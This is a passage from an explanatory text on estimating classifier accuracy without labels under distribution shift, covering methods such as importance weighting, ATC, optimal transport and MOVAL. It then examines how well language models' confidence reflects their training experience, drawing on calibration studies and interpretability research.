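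Choosing between these assumptions requires knowledge of the subject. Illness causes spots, so label shift is the more natural assumption if the new clinic differs only in seeing fewer ill patients. Neither assumption holds if the new clinic's scanner misses faint spots.

### Reweighting labelled examples

*Importance weighting* makes labelled data resemble operational data by counting some examples more than others. Under covariate shift, an example's weight is the frequency of its input in the operational data divided by the frequency of that input in the labelled data. In the clinic example, scans with spots get a weight of 0.36/0.60, or 0.6, and clear scans get 0.64/0.40, or 1.6. The classifier is wrong about healthy patients with spots, who make up 15% of the labelled data, and ill patients without spots, who make up 5%. Its estimated error rate on the operational data is therefore 0.15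 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1.6, or 17%.

Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead. Ill patients get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and healthy ones get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives an estimated error rate of 28%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes two standard ways to find the new class frequencies needed for these weights. One uses the classifier's known error rates for each class, as in the calculation that gave 10% ill. The other starts from the old frequencies, adjusts each input's probabilities to fit them, averages the results to update the frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies settle. The second method needs accurate probabilities for every class, not just the most likely one.

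Under label shift, a classifier's accuracy within each class doesn't change, so its overall accuracy can't fall below its accuracy on the worst class, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Finding this minimum requires no operational data. For the scan classifier, the minimum is 70%, which it would reach if every patient were healthy.

*Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias* (2011), a paper on classifying variable stars, notes that no weighting of the training data can ensure good results in regions the data doesn't cover. Reweighting is also unreliable where the data is sparse. If 20 of 1,000 labelled scenes are at night but 40% of operational scenes are, each labelled night scene gets a weight of 20, so one more mistake among them would lower the estimated accuracy by two percentage points.

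### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy is its average confidence on the operational data. This estimate is too high if the shift from training to operational data has made the classifier overconfident.

Several methods try to correct for overconfidence with labelled data. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 held-out examples right with an average confidence of 0.94, and its average confidence on 1,000 operational inputs is 0.88. The *average confidence* method estimates its operational accuracy as 88%. *Difference of confidences* subtracts the 6-point fall in average confidence from the held-out accuracy of 90%, which gives 84%. This method assumes that the classifier is overconfident by the same amount on both sets of data.

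Garg and colleagues introduced *Average Thresholded Confidence* (ATC), which estimates accuracy using a confidence cut-off matched to the known error rate. The classifier made 100 mistakes on the held-out examples, so the developer chooses a cut-off, say 0.70, that exactly 100 of those examples fall below. If 230 of 1,000 operational inputs fall below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 77%. The inputs below the cut-off need not be the mislabelled ones, but ATC assumes that their number still equals the number of mistakes after the shift.

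Importance weighting can also use conviction in place of the original features. Suppose the classifier was right on 50 of the 100 held-out examples with conviction below 0.70 and on 850 of the 900 above it. If these accuracies hold on the operational data, where 23% of examples fall below 0.70, its overall accuracy there is 0.23 × 50% + 0.77 × 94.4%, or about 84%. Estimates from the same outputs now range from 77% to 88%, and we cannot tell from the unlabelled data which is closest to the true accuracy.

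Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images and text, with shifts that included corrupted pictures, newly collected datasets and unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The researchers add that ATC, like every other method, must fail under some shifts.

### Finding quasars without labels

Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. *Confidence-Based Performance Estimation* (CBPE), from the software company NannyML, uses calibrated probabilities to estimate how many labels of each kind are right. If *p* is the probability that an input is positive, a positive label adds *p* to the expected number of true positives and 1 − *p* to the false positives. A negative label adds *p* to the false negatives and 1 − *p* to the true negatives. For four inputs with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.5,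 the expected counts are 1.6 true positives, 0.4 false positives, 0.5 false negatives and 1.5 true negatives. The estimated accuracy is 3.1/4, or 0.78. The F1 score, which was used earlier for anomaly detection, is

true positives / (true positives + half of all the errors),

or 1.6/(1.6 + 0.45), which is also 0.78 here.

Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources*, trained three classifiers to identify quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies, using brightness at several wavelengths. They trained the classifiers on a small sample of objects from one part of the sky and tested them on the rest of a survey of 351,089 objects. The true F1 score was about 0.8 over most of the sky, but fell to about 0.2 in two areas where the Milky Way adds large numbers of stars.

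The estimates followed both drops closely, differing from the true score by an average of 11% to 12% of its value and explaining 74% to 92% of its variation. This is strong evidence that the method can detect a severe decline, at least when an object with a given appearance is about as likely to be a quasar as before. In preliminary tests on other datasets, Humphrey and colleagues found that the estimates were less accurate under concept drift, where the likelihood of a class given an object's features changes.

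A later search had no correct labels for comparison. *Identifying type II quasars at intermediate redshift with few-shot learning photometric classification* (2024) estimates its classifier's accuracy at 0.90 and its precision, the share of positive labels that are right, at 0.92. It estimates recall, the share of actual positives found, at only 0.26 and attributes this to a deliberately high cut-off. The recall estimate is useful because accuracy alone would not show that the search probably missed about three quarters of these quasars. However, all three estimates depend on calibration that nobody could check on the unlabelled objects.

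### Disagreement between classifiers

Without labels, a developer can estimate a classifier's accuracy by counting how often a second classifier disagrees with it on operational data and treating every disagreement as a mistake by the first. According to *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), this works when the second classifier agrees with the first wherever the first is right and disagrees wherever it is wrong. The first condition usually holds approximately, because both classifiers learned from the same data, but the second condition often fails because they tend to make similar mistakes. If the first classifier is right on 80% of inputs, and the second agrees on all of those and repeats half of the first's mistakes, they disagree on only 10% of inputs and the estimated accuracy is 90%.

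A related method takes two networks that differ only in the randomness of their training and estimates their error rate from how often they disagree. Suppose 90% of such networks would label an input A and 10% would label it B. Two networks chosen at random disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If the ensemble of networks is calibrated, A is right 90% of the time on inputs like this, and a random network is wrong 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. But if A is right only 60% of the time, the error rate is 42%, while the networks still disagree 18% of the time. This method therefore needs the ensemble to be calibrated on the operational data.

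Chen and colleagues try to uncover shared mistakes by training in rounds. An ensemble flags the inputs on which most of its members disagree with the original classifier. Each flagged input gets a provisional label different from the classifier's, and a new ensemble learns partly from these labels. The provisional labels need not all be correct, as long as the new ensemble keeps disagreeing with the classifier on the flagged inputs and finds more mistakes among the others. The estimated accuracy is the share of inputs still unflagged after the last round.

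The method improved on earlier ones across 59 tasks with images and text. It cut the estimation error by at least 70% on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Its guarantee requires the ensemble to be either right or divided on the classifier's remaining mistakes. Networks that all measure brightness instead of recognising tanks would not meet this condition, because they would agree on the same wrong answers.

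### Using the expected share of each class

Sometimes a developer knows roughly how common each class should be, and a classifier whose labels don't fit those shares must be making mistakes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to monitor radar detectors at sea, which separate targets such as ships and buoys from clutter, the echoes from waves and other background.

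Suppose a detector labels 20 of 100 echoes "target" and 80 "clutter", with a conviction of 0.95 each time. The error rate estimated from average confidence is 5%. But if half of the echoes are targets, as in the training data, at least 30 of the "clutter" labels must be wrong. Zang and colleagues prove that such a mismatch between the predicted and true class proportions always gives a lower bound on the error rate, which is 30% in this case.

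Their estimator is based on *optimal transport*, a way of matching two collections with the lowest total penalty. Here it assigns 50 "target" and 50 "clutter" labels to the 100 echoes so that they contradict the detector as little as possible. Each assigned label has a penalty of 0.05 if it matches the detector's label and 0.95 if it contradicts it. The best assignment has 70 matches and 30 contradictions, and its average penalty, 0.32, is the estimated error rate. Zang and colleagues prove that this estimate is always at least half the lower bound.

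They also show why average confidence tends to be too optimistic. Using average confidence amounts to doing the same calculation with the detector's own labels in place of the expected ones, and those labels give the lowest error estimate of any set. A detector that confidently labels everything "clutter" would therefore get an estimated error rate near zero.

Zang and colleagues tested the estimator on 71 recordings from a radar on the Chinese coast, made over three days in calmer and rougher seas. They trained each of eight detectors on a different recording and estimated its error rate on the other 70. They grouped the results by true error rate and weighted the groups equally, so that the many easy cases would not hide failures on hard ones. With two classes, estimates from average confidence were off by 32.2 percentage points and those from ATC by 27.1. Optimal transport was off by 3.8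 points, or 2.2 with an added cut-off like ATC's. With five classes, optimal transport with the cut-off was off by 6.2 points and ATC by 31.8.

These results depend on the share of each class staying the same. If only 20 of the 100 echoes in the example were targets and the detector had labelled every echo correctly, the method would still give an error rate of 32%. The comparisons varied the sea conditions and the number of classes, but not the share of targets. On a route where traffic varies, the method could give a high error rate on a quiet day even if the detector was working well.

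### How the methods compare

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared many of these methods on 18 groups of shifted images and added their own, FRAP. FRAP uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, as an outside reference. It rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble the classifier's and mixes the two, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It then uses the mixture in place of the missing label, scores how well the classifier's output agrees with it, and applies a cut-off as ATC does.

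The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, with the smallest and largest averages for any group of images.

| Method | What must stay the same | Average error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by confidence | Accuracy at each level of confidence | 13.8 | 3.7–23.6 |
| Average confidence | Calibration | 12.3 | 2.0–22.1 |
| Difference of confidences | Gap between confidence and accuracy | 12.7 | 2.0–22.4 |
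| Disagreement between two networks | Calibration of the ensemble | 14.9 | 6.0–31.3 |
| ATC | Match between the error rate and the share below the cut-off | 8.5 | 2.5–19.5 |
| Optimal transport with a cut-off | Share of each class, and the match at the cut-off | 6.7 | 1.9–13.8 |
| FRAP with CLIP | Link between errors and disagreement with the mixture | 6.5 | 2.1–12.4 |

No method was best on every dataset. On handwritten digits, average confidence misestimated accuracy by 2.0 points and ATC by 10.3. On one set of photographs of living things, the errors were 22.1 points for average confidence and 11.1 for ATC. A developer without labels can't tell which of these situations applies. Optimal transport had a much smaller advantage over ATC here than in the radar study, although the two studies averaged their errors differently.

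CLIP's output explains only part of FRAP's result. When Li and colleagues replaced it with random probabilities, the average error rose from 6.5 to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC. Treating CLIP's labels as correct gave an error of 10.3 points. An outside model helps, but its labels are a poor substitute for real ones. FRAP did worst on handwritten digits.

### Tests on medical data

A hospital often needs to know more than a classifier's overall accuracy. If 2% of patients have a disease, a classifier that misses all of them can still be 98% accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that calibrates each predicted class separately because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Salamon and colleagues also recommend calibrating each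 class separately.

The tests of MOVAL covered six tasks and 6,572 sets of conditions, including skin photographs from seven other collections and scans of hearts, prostates and brains from different machines. For classification, which also included two sets of everyday photographs, the final version, which averages three estimates, had an error of 3.1 percentage points in estimated accuracy, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Its errors were much larger for sensitivity (also called recall), at 15.8 points, and precision, at 24.1. A hospital could therefore get a good estimate of a classifier's accuracy but a poor one of the share of cancers it finds.

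MOVAL did better at *segmentation*, where a classifier labels every point in a scan, for instance to outline a brain lesion. Its estimates of the F1 score were off by 3.4 points for two-dimensional heart images and 7.7 for three-dimensional scans, in both cases about half the error of the best existing method. However, the three estimates that MOVAL averages differed between tasks and measures, so a hospital with a new task may not match these results.

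The tool is mainly meant to handle changes in how machines record images. Its developers warn that it can fail if patients differ from those in the labelled data or if doctors have changed how they assign labels. Correcting each class separately only partly reduces its sensitivity to label shift. When a test on everyday photographs included only the two rarest classes, separate corrections reduced the average error across several methods from 27.0 to 21.7 points. The developers also advise against relying on the precision estimate alone when the positive class is very rare, because doing so could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

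Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a method called SUDO in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*. They group operational inputs by the classifier's probability, then temporarily give a sample from one group a label such as "healthy". They train a new classifier to separate this sample from known "ill" examples, and test it on held-out data with correct labels. Then they repeat the process, labelling the sample "ill" and using known "healthy" examples. If the new classifier performs much better with one temporary label than with the other, the group probably belongs mostly to that class. If it performs about equally well with both, the group is probably mixed, and the original classifier's labels for it deserve less trust.

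The correlation between SUDO's scores and the true share of positive cases in each group had a strength of 0.76 for one skin classifier, 0.79 for tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital and 0.95 for clinical notes about cancer patients. For notes without correct labels, Kiyasseh and colleagues used survival as an indirect check, since the classifier was judging how well each patient could function. The scores correlated with median survival at 0.97. This supports the ranking of the groups but doesn't show what share of the labels are right.

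In simulations, the scores became unreliable when the two classes changed drastically in relation to each other. The scores also depend on correct labels in the held-out data. When Kiyasseh and colleagues flipped half of those labels at random, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33. This was an extreme test, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information when there are only two classes.

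### Testing for a fall in accuracy

Deciding whether to use a classifier may not require an exact estimate of its accuracy. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether accuracy on a user's data has fallen by more than a set margin. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive", and "inconclusive" can mean either that the classifier has got worse or that the sample is too small to tell.

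The filter calculates 12 signals from the classifier's output for each input, including the highest probability, the ratio of the top two probabilities, the entropy, and the size and spread of the raw scores. A logistic regression trained on separate labelled examples uses these signals to estimate the probability that the classifier's label is right. Averaging these probabilities over the developer's test data and over the user's data gives an estimated accuracy for each.

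The filter then applies a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The test assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin, and the filter returns "suitable" only if the data make this implausible. Suppose the estimated accuracies are 90% on the test data and 89% on the user's, the margin is three points, and the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,000 inputs in each set, the difference has a standard error of 0.9 points. The estimated fall of one point is two points smaller than the margin, or 2.2 standard errors, which is enough for "suitable" at the 5% level. With 200 inputs in each set, the standard error is 2 points and the result is "inconclusive".

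At the 5% level, the filter should wrongly return "suitable" at most 5% of the time when accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. But this guarantee applies to true accuracy only if the user knows how far the estimates are from it. Suppose the margin is three points, and the logistic regression overestimates accuracy by one point on the test data and by four on the user's data. A true fall of four points would then appear as a fall of one and pass, so the margin has to shrink to zero. Pouget and colleagues state that without this correction the filter can't guarantee any limit on false approvals, and measuring the correction takes some labelled data from the user.

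The experiments set the margin to zero and left it uncorrected, so they show how the filter performs without the guarantee. They covered satellite images, cell images and online comments. On satellite images from later years or other regions, the filter wrongly returned "suitable" in 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen, and on shifted cell images in 3.1%. In nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images, it never returned "suitable" for a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than three points. When accuracy had risen by more than three points, it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time.

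Those trials are not all independent, because they combine the same 46 sets of user data with three copies of the classifier and 210 ways of dividing the labelled data. The filter is also designed only for covariate shift, and it assumes that users supply a representative sample. In the example at the start of this section, the filter would give the same result whether the positive labels were right 90% or 60% of the time.

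### When the population changes and the data is faulty

An unusual input can mean that the world has changed or that something has gone wrong with the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. If many customers seem to have stopped listening, they may have lost interest, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or the software may have failed to match customers with their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case they are no more likely to cancel than before.

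Leest and colleagues simulated both problems and compared two estimators. Importance weighting assumes that an input means the same as before, so it treats a zero as a real loss of interest. A version of optimal transport pairs each current customer with a past one and uses the past customer's label, assuming that the records have changed but the outcomes haven't. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score and the error from assuming that nothing has changed.

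| What changed | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true, but its estimate was worse than the old score when the assumption was false or both problems occurred together.

Leest and colleagues propose to reproduce both changes on old data with known labels. If logs show that half of the current listening records are missing, the program replaces the listening records of a random half of the old customers with zeros. It then reweights the old customers to match the current ones, using only features that the fault didn't affect, such as country or age. It runs the classifier on the altered data and compares the predictions with the known labels.

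In tests on 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, the combined method had an average error of 2.6 points in the F1 score, on a scale of 100. The average error was 4.0 for importance weighting, 4.8 for assuming no change, and 12.2 for optimal transport. For the music service, the combined method had an error of 6.8 points and importance weighting 9.9. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change was slightly better, with an error of 2.9 points against 3.4 for the combined method.

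The same calculation can estimate how much a repair would help. In one simulated week at the music service, many customers' profiles failed to load, but fixing this would hardly have improved the predictions. In another week, correcting the currency units in the payment data would have helped the most. Without reweighting, the method estimated that this repair would make the predictions slightly worse.

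In the main tests, the method had information about every fault, which engineers may not have. When four faults occurred together and the method had information about only some of them, its estimates got worse. The method can also miss a change in the population that doesn't show up in the unaffected features. In the eighth week of a 12-week simulation, the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before and the classifier's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not reflect the drop. The simulated faults did not cause the fall, and Leest and colleagues did not establish what did. The correct labels would have revealed it, but they took 37 days to arrive.

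## Do language models know how much experience lies behind their labels?

A language model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones well, and it tends to be lower on subjects that are rare in the training data. But it doesn't measure experience, because rewording the prompt or training the model on something else can change its confidence without changing how much it has learned about the subject.

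To use a language model as a classifier, a developer writes a prompt that describes the categories, perhaps with a few examples, and the model writes a label. The developer has no set of labelled training cases to count. The model's training data is trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of assorted text, and most companies keep it secret, so outsiders can't check how much of it resembles a given input. Schmaltz's neighbour count covers only the examples used to train a small added network, not the language model's own training data.

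### Three kinds of confidence

A language model's conviction is the probability it gives to the tokens of its label, so it depends partly on the label's wording and length. If a model gives "spam" a probability of 0.5 and "junk" 0.4, it has put 0.9 on the message being unwanted, but the top label shows only 0.5. A label of three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each gets 0.73 overall, while a one-token label with the same probability per token gets 0.9.

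A developer can instead ask the model to write down its confidence as a number, called its *stated confidence*, or train it to predict whether it will answer correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained models to estimate "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before the models propose any answer. They also measured "P(True)", the probability a model gives to the word "True" when a prompt shows it a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is right. The P(IK) predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there. Trained predictions like these lead to the same regress as the robots' second-level assessments.

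*Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives a good reason for token probabilities and stated confidence to differ. Suppose a model has to choose between two labels, and on inputs like this one the likelier label is right 70% of the time. A model that always writes the likelier label is right 70% of the time, but one that writes it 70% of the time and the other label 30% of the time is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers should therefore push the likelier label's token probability towards 1, even though a well-calibrated confidence would be 0.7. On this view, token probabilities were never meant to be calibrated, even though researchers test them for calibration.

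*Express Your Doubts* also describes a general finding that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, harms calibration. The newer *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found no general harm across 41 models, which sorted requests by what the user wanted without being given labelled examples. Tuning cut the calibration error of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.173 to 0.066, but the worst of the 41, a small tuned model called SmolLM2, had an error of 0.768. These figures come from 500 requests and are based on token probabilities, so the label-length problem described above applies to them.

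Average calibration on one dataset can also fail to show that tuning has made calibration worse elsewhere. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that tuned models became significantly miscalibrated in languages with little training data, even when the tuning data contained no text in those languages. The tuning gave the models no more experience of those languages, so it must have changed the relation between confidence and accuracy in some other way.

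Stated confidence does surprisingly well on simple questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave the same 100 trivia questions to models from two families. After they corrected mistakes in the answer key, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Another common method, generating three extra answers and counting how many agree, reached only 0.765 and 0.790, and combining the two brought no reliable benefit. All three extra answers repeated the original mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A model that has learned something false will tend to repeat it, much as the members of an ensemble can share an error.

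With only eight or nine errors, one more error stated with more confidence than every right answer would cut an AUROC of 0.95 to about 0.85. Meyer and colleagues also asked again for confidence in the same answers, using prompts with an equivalent meaning. The stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8, even though the amount of relevant training data was the same for both prompts.

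### Counting what a model has read

A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can count how often it mentions a subject. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. When they retrained a model without some of these documents, its accuracy on the corresponding questions fell, so the relation is at least partly causal.

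*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined this relation at six stages in the training of OLMo, a model with public training data. Across languages, the chance of recalling a fact rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency. The pattern appeared early in training and grew stronger. This means that going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so each extra mention of a common fact adds very little.

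*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts facts crudely, treating a fact as present whenever both of its names occur in one sentence. By that rule, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie left Warsaw for Paris" both count as evidence of her birthplace, while "She was born there" doesn't count. The rule takes so little computation that it can be applied to a whole training corpus, and these errors may matter little when the counts range from a handful to many thousands.

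The evidence so far concerns accuracy, but a classifier whose confidence reflected its experience would also be less sure when it had seen fewer examples. *ComparisonQA* (2024) tested 16 models on questions about common and rare knowledge, and all of them were more uncertain about rare knowledge. It measured uncertainty from token probabilities for open models and from the models' own stated uncertainty for closed ones, so the figures for the two groups aren't comparable.

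This is good evidence that confidence moves in the right direction, but it doesn't show that confidence moves far enough. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% on common subjects to 50% on rare ones, while average confidence falls from 92% to 80%. Confidence is lower where the model has less experience, but on rare subjects it is still 30 points too high.

If the counts are available, a system can use them instead of the model's confidence. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) does this to decide when a model should look something up rather than rely on what it learned in training. It counts how often names appear, alone and together, in OLMo-2's roughly four trillion training tokens. It also uses these counts for models whose training data is secret, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on the grounds that large collections of web text overlap substantially. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) likewise tries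 using OLMo's data as a proxy for Llama's and Qwen's, but acknowledges that nobody knows how much they overlap.

The substitute is plausible for subjects that the public web covers heavily or hardly at all. It will be wrong about text that one company licensed or generated, and about anything written after the public collection ended. For labelling tasks, it can also be unclear which documents count as relevant. A question about a birthplace contains names that a program can search for, but a letter of complaint that a model has to file under "billing" or "delivery" may contain none. The studies above don't try to resolve this problem.

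### Where stated confidence comes from

Researchers can also start from a stated confidence and look for the training examples that produced it. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method for this called TracVC. For each answer, TracVC retrieves ten training examples whose wording resembles the question and answer, and ten whose wording resembles the statement of confidence. It then estimates which group had more influence on the stated confidence. The model's "content groundness" is the share of cases in which the first group had more influence.

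If stated confidence reflected experience, that share should be close to 100%. In tests on five sets of questions, the models fell short. The paper concludes that the models partly imitate how people write when they are certain. A model might give 95% because confident-sounding answers in its training data usually came with such numbers, whatever the topic.

The method finds relevant examples by shared words, so it can miss a passage that covers the same subject in different words, which would make the confidence look less grounded than it is. It also measures the influence of examples rather than their quantity, and one striking document could have more influence than a hundred dull ones.

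An experiment on models that write out their reasoning provides similar evidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used regression to find short phrases in the reasoning that went with higher or lower confidence. Preventing the model from writing those phrases, or inserting them, changed the confidence estimates, which shows that the phrases affect confidence rather than merely accompany it. But the paper also found that the phrases matter for the model's performance. Some of the change in confidence may therefore be justified, because a model that can't write "wait" may also be less likely to correct itself.

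### Features that respond to known names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for a signal that comes before the model produces any statement. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the model names of athletes, films, songs and cities, and divided the names by whether the model could correctly recall facts about them. Some features were active mainly for known names, and others mainly for unknown ones.

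The features also affected what the model did. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer questions about people it could normally describe. Strengthening a "known" feature made it more likely to invent facts about names it had no information on. So the model has an internal signal related to experience that affects whether it answers.

However, the signal responds only to a name, and a name can appear thousands of times in a model's training data without the fact in question. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a probable case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make it decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names that switch this default off. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.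 His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model apparently couldn't recall which papers were his.

The same failure could easily affect labels. A model judging whether a new drug is safe for children may recognise the manufacturer and the disease but have no information about the drug. Counting every document that mentions the manufacturer would overstate the model's experience with the drug. Distances inside a network can mislead in the same way, as with the dogs that looked like familiar cats.

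### Confidence in rare programming languages

Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that people who perform worst at a task tend to overestimate their performance the most. Psychologists still dispute whether this "Dunning-Kruger effect" has a cognitive cause or is a statistical artefact, such as regression to the mean.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) looks for the same pattern in six language models, including GPT-4o, o1 and the much smaller Mistral 7B. The models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and, after each answer, rated their confidence from 0 to 1. A model's average rating for a language is its "absolute confidence" in that language. The researchers also showed the models pairs of questions and asked which one they were more confident of answering. They converted these choices into scores with the Elo system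 used for chess players, counting the chosen question as the winner of each pair. They calculated overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence.

The reported pattern matches the human one. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Individual models were most overconfident in programming languages where they did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, their confidence was about right or too low. Since models have far more Python than Ceylon to learn from, this would mean that confidence falls more slowly than experience.

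The paper's statistics support this less well than its graphs do. Its main tables correlate accuracy with the gap between absolute confidence and the confidence scores from paired comparisons, not with overconfidence. The correlation is positive, at 0.775 by one measure. The text acknowledges that this gap grows as performance improves, which is the reverse of the headline claim. One table also gives identical results for the 37 languages and the six models, with a p-value of about two in a hundred million. Six models can't produce a p-value that small, because two rankings of six items match perfectly by chance one time in 720. The figures for the models are probably a copy of those for the languages.

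Using scores from paired comparisons to compare models creates another problem, which absolute confidence doesn't have. The researchers rescaled the scores so that each model's lowest-ranked question gets 0 and its highest gets 1. The average then tends to be near 0.5, however good the model is. If the average is 0.5 for every model, a model with 40% accuracy will seem 10 points overconfident and one with 80% accuracy will seem 30 points underconfident.

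The two parts of the statistical objection to the human effect don't apply equally here. The first is that some people with the lowest scores on a short test were unlucky, and their self-assessments look inflated because their scores are lower than they deserve. Luck can't explain much here, because most of the languages had about 1,000 questions, which gives the accuracy a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Even Ceylon, with 90 questions, has a standard error of only about 5 points.

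The other part of the objection is harder to answer. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if confidence hardly varies, low accuracy produces high overconfidence by arithmetic alone. A model that assigns 0.8 confidence to every answer is 30 points overconfident in a language where it gets half the questions right, and 10 points underconfident where it gets 90% right. This pattern can appear even if weak performers are no worse than strong ones at recognizing their own errors.

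That would give psychologists a reason to doubt the effect, but it hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust a label, because confidence that stays at 0.8 while accuracy falls from 90% to 50% is misleading whatever the cause. The paper leaves the cause open and notes that several explanations of the human effect, such as a lack of incentive to judge oneself accurately, don't apply directly to language models.

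The researchers also compared the models' confidence with three rankings of how widely programmers use each language, and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.80. This is the closest the study comes to measuring experience. But popularity is only a rough guide to how much of a language the training data contains, and the correlations in the table are with confidence rather than overconfidence.

### Telescope images and fifteen examples

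Astronomers search for exploding stars by subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one. Most of the candidates this produces are "bogus", such as streaks left by cosmic rays or satellites. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro sort candidates into real and bogus. For each of three telescopes, the prompt contained written instructions and 15 examples, each with a new image, an old image, their difference and an astronomer's explanation. The model wrote a label and an explanation for every candidate.

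The model was right on 91.9% of candidates from ATLAS, 93.4% from MeerLICHT and 94.1% from Pan-STARRS. Specialised networks commonly exceed 98%, but they learn from far larger sets of labelled images. Using fewer examples in the prompt lowered accuracy on MeerLICHT by only about 0.5 points with 12 examples and 1.4 points with six, but by 6.9 points with three. Three examples are too few to teach a model to recognise a cosmic ray, so the number of examples in the prompt badly understates its relevant experience, most of which must have come from its original training and the written instructions.

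Stoppa and colleagues then had Gemini rate its own explanations for coherence, from 0 for a complete hallucination to 5 for a perfect description. Explanations for mislabelled candidates tended to get lower ratings, both in a sample of 200 and in the full set of about 3,200. Twelve astronomers rated the same 200 explanations. Their average rating was above 4, and they also gave lower ratings where the label was wrong.

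The coherence score measures how well an explanation describes the images. It doesn't estimate the probability that the label is right or how many similar images the model has learned from. A coherent explanation can still lead to the wrong label, for example if it accurately describes a round, bright spot that is an artefact. Stoppa and colleagues report a strong correlation between low scores and mistakes, but they don't say what share of mistakes a particular cut-off would catch or how many correct labels it would also flag.

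They used the low scores to choose a few difficult candidates and added them to the prompt as examples. Accuracy on MeerLICHT rose from 93.4% to about 96.7%, which would cut errors from roughly 210 to 105. This is a practical use of self-assessment, since an astronomer has to label only the doubtful cases. The gain may be somewhat overstated, though, because the difficult examples came from the same collection used to measure it.

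About six months later, Stoppa and colleagues repeated the test with five new sets of 15 ordinary examples, running each set five times. Accuracy averaged 96.2% and barely differed between sets. Google had updated the model without changing its name, and the update appears to have helped almost as much as the difficult examples had. After such an update, a previously measured relation between coherence scores and errors may no longer hold.

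### How often current models guess

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are now old models. For the current ones, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes figures on how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. The "hallucination rate", as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

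incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

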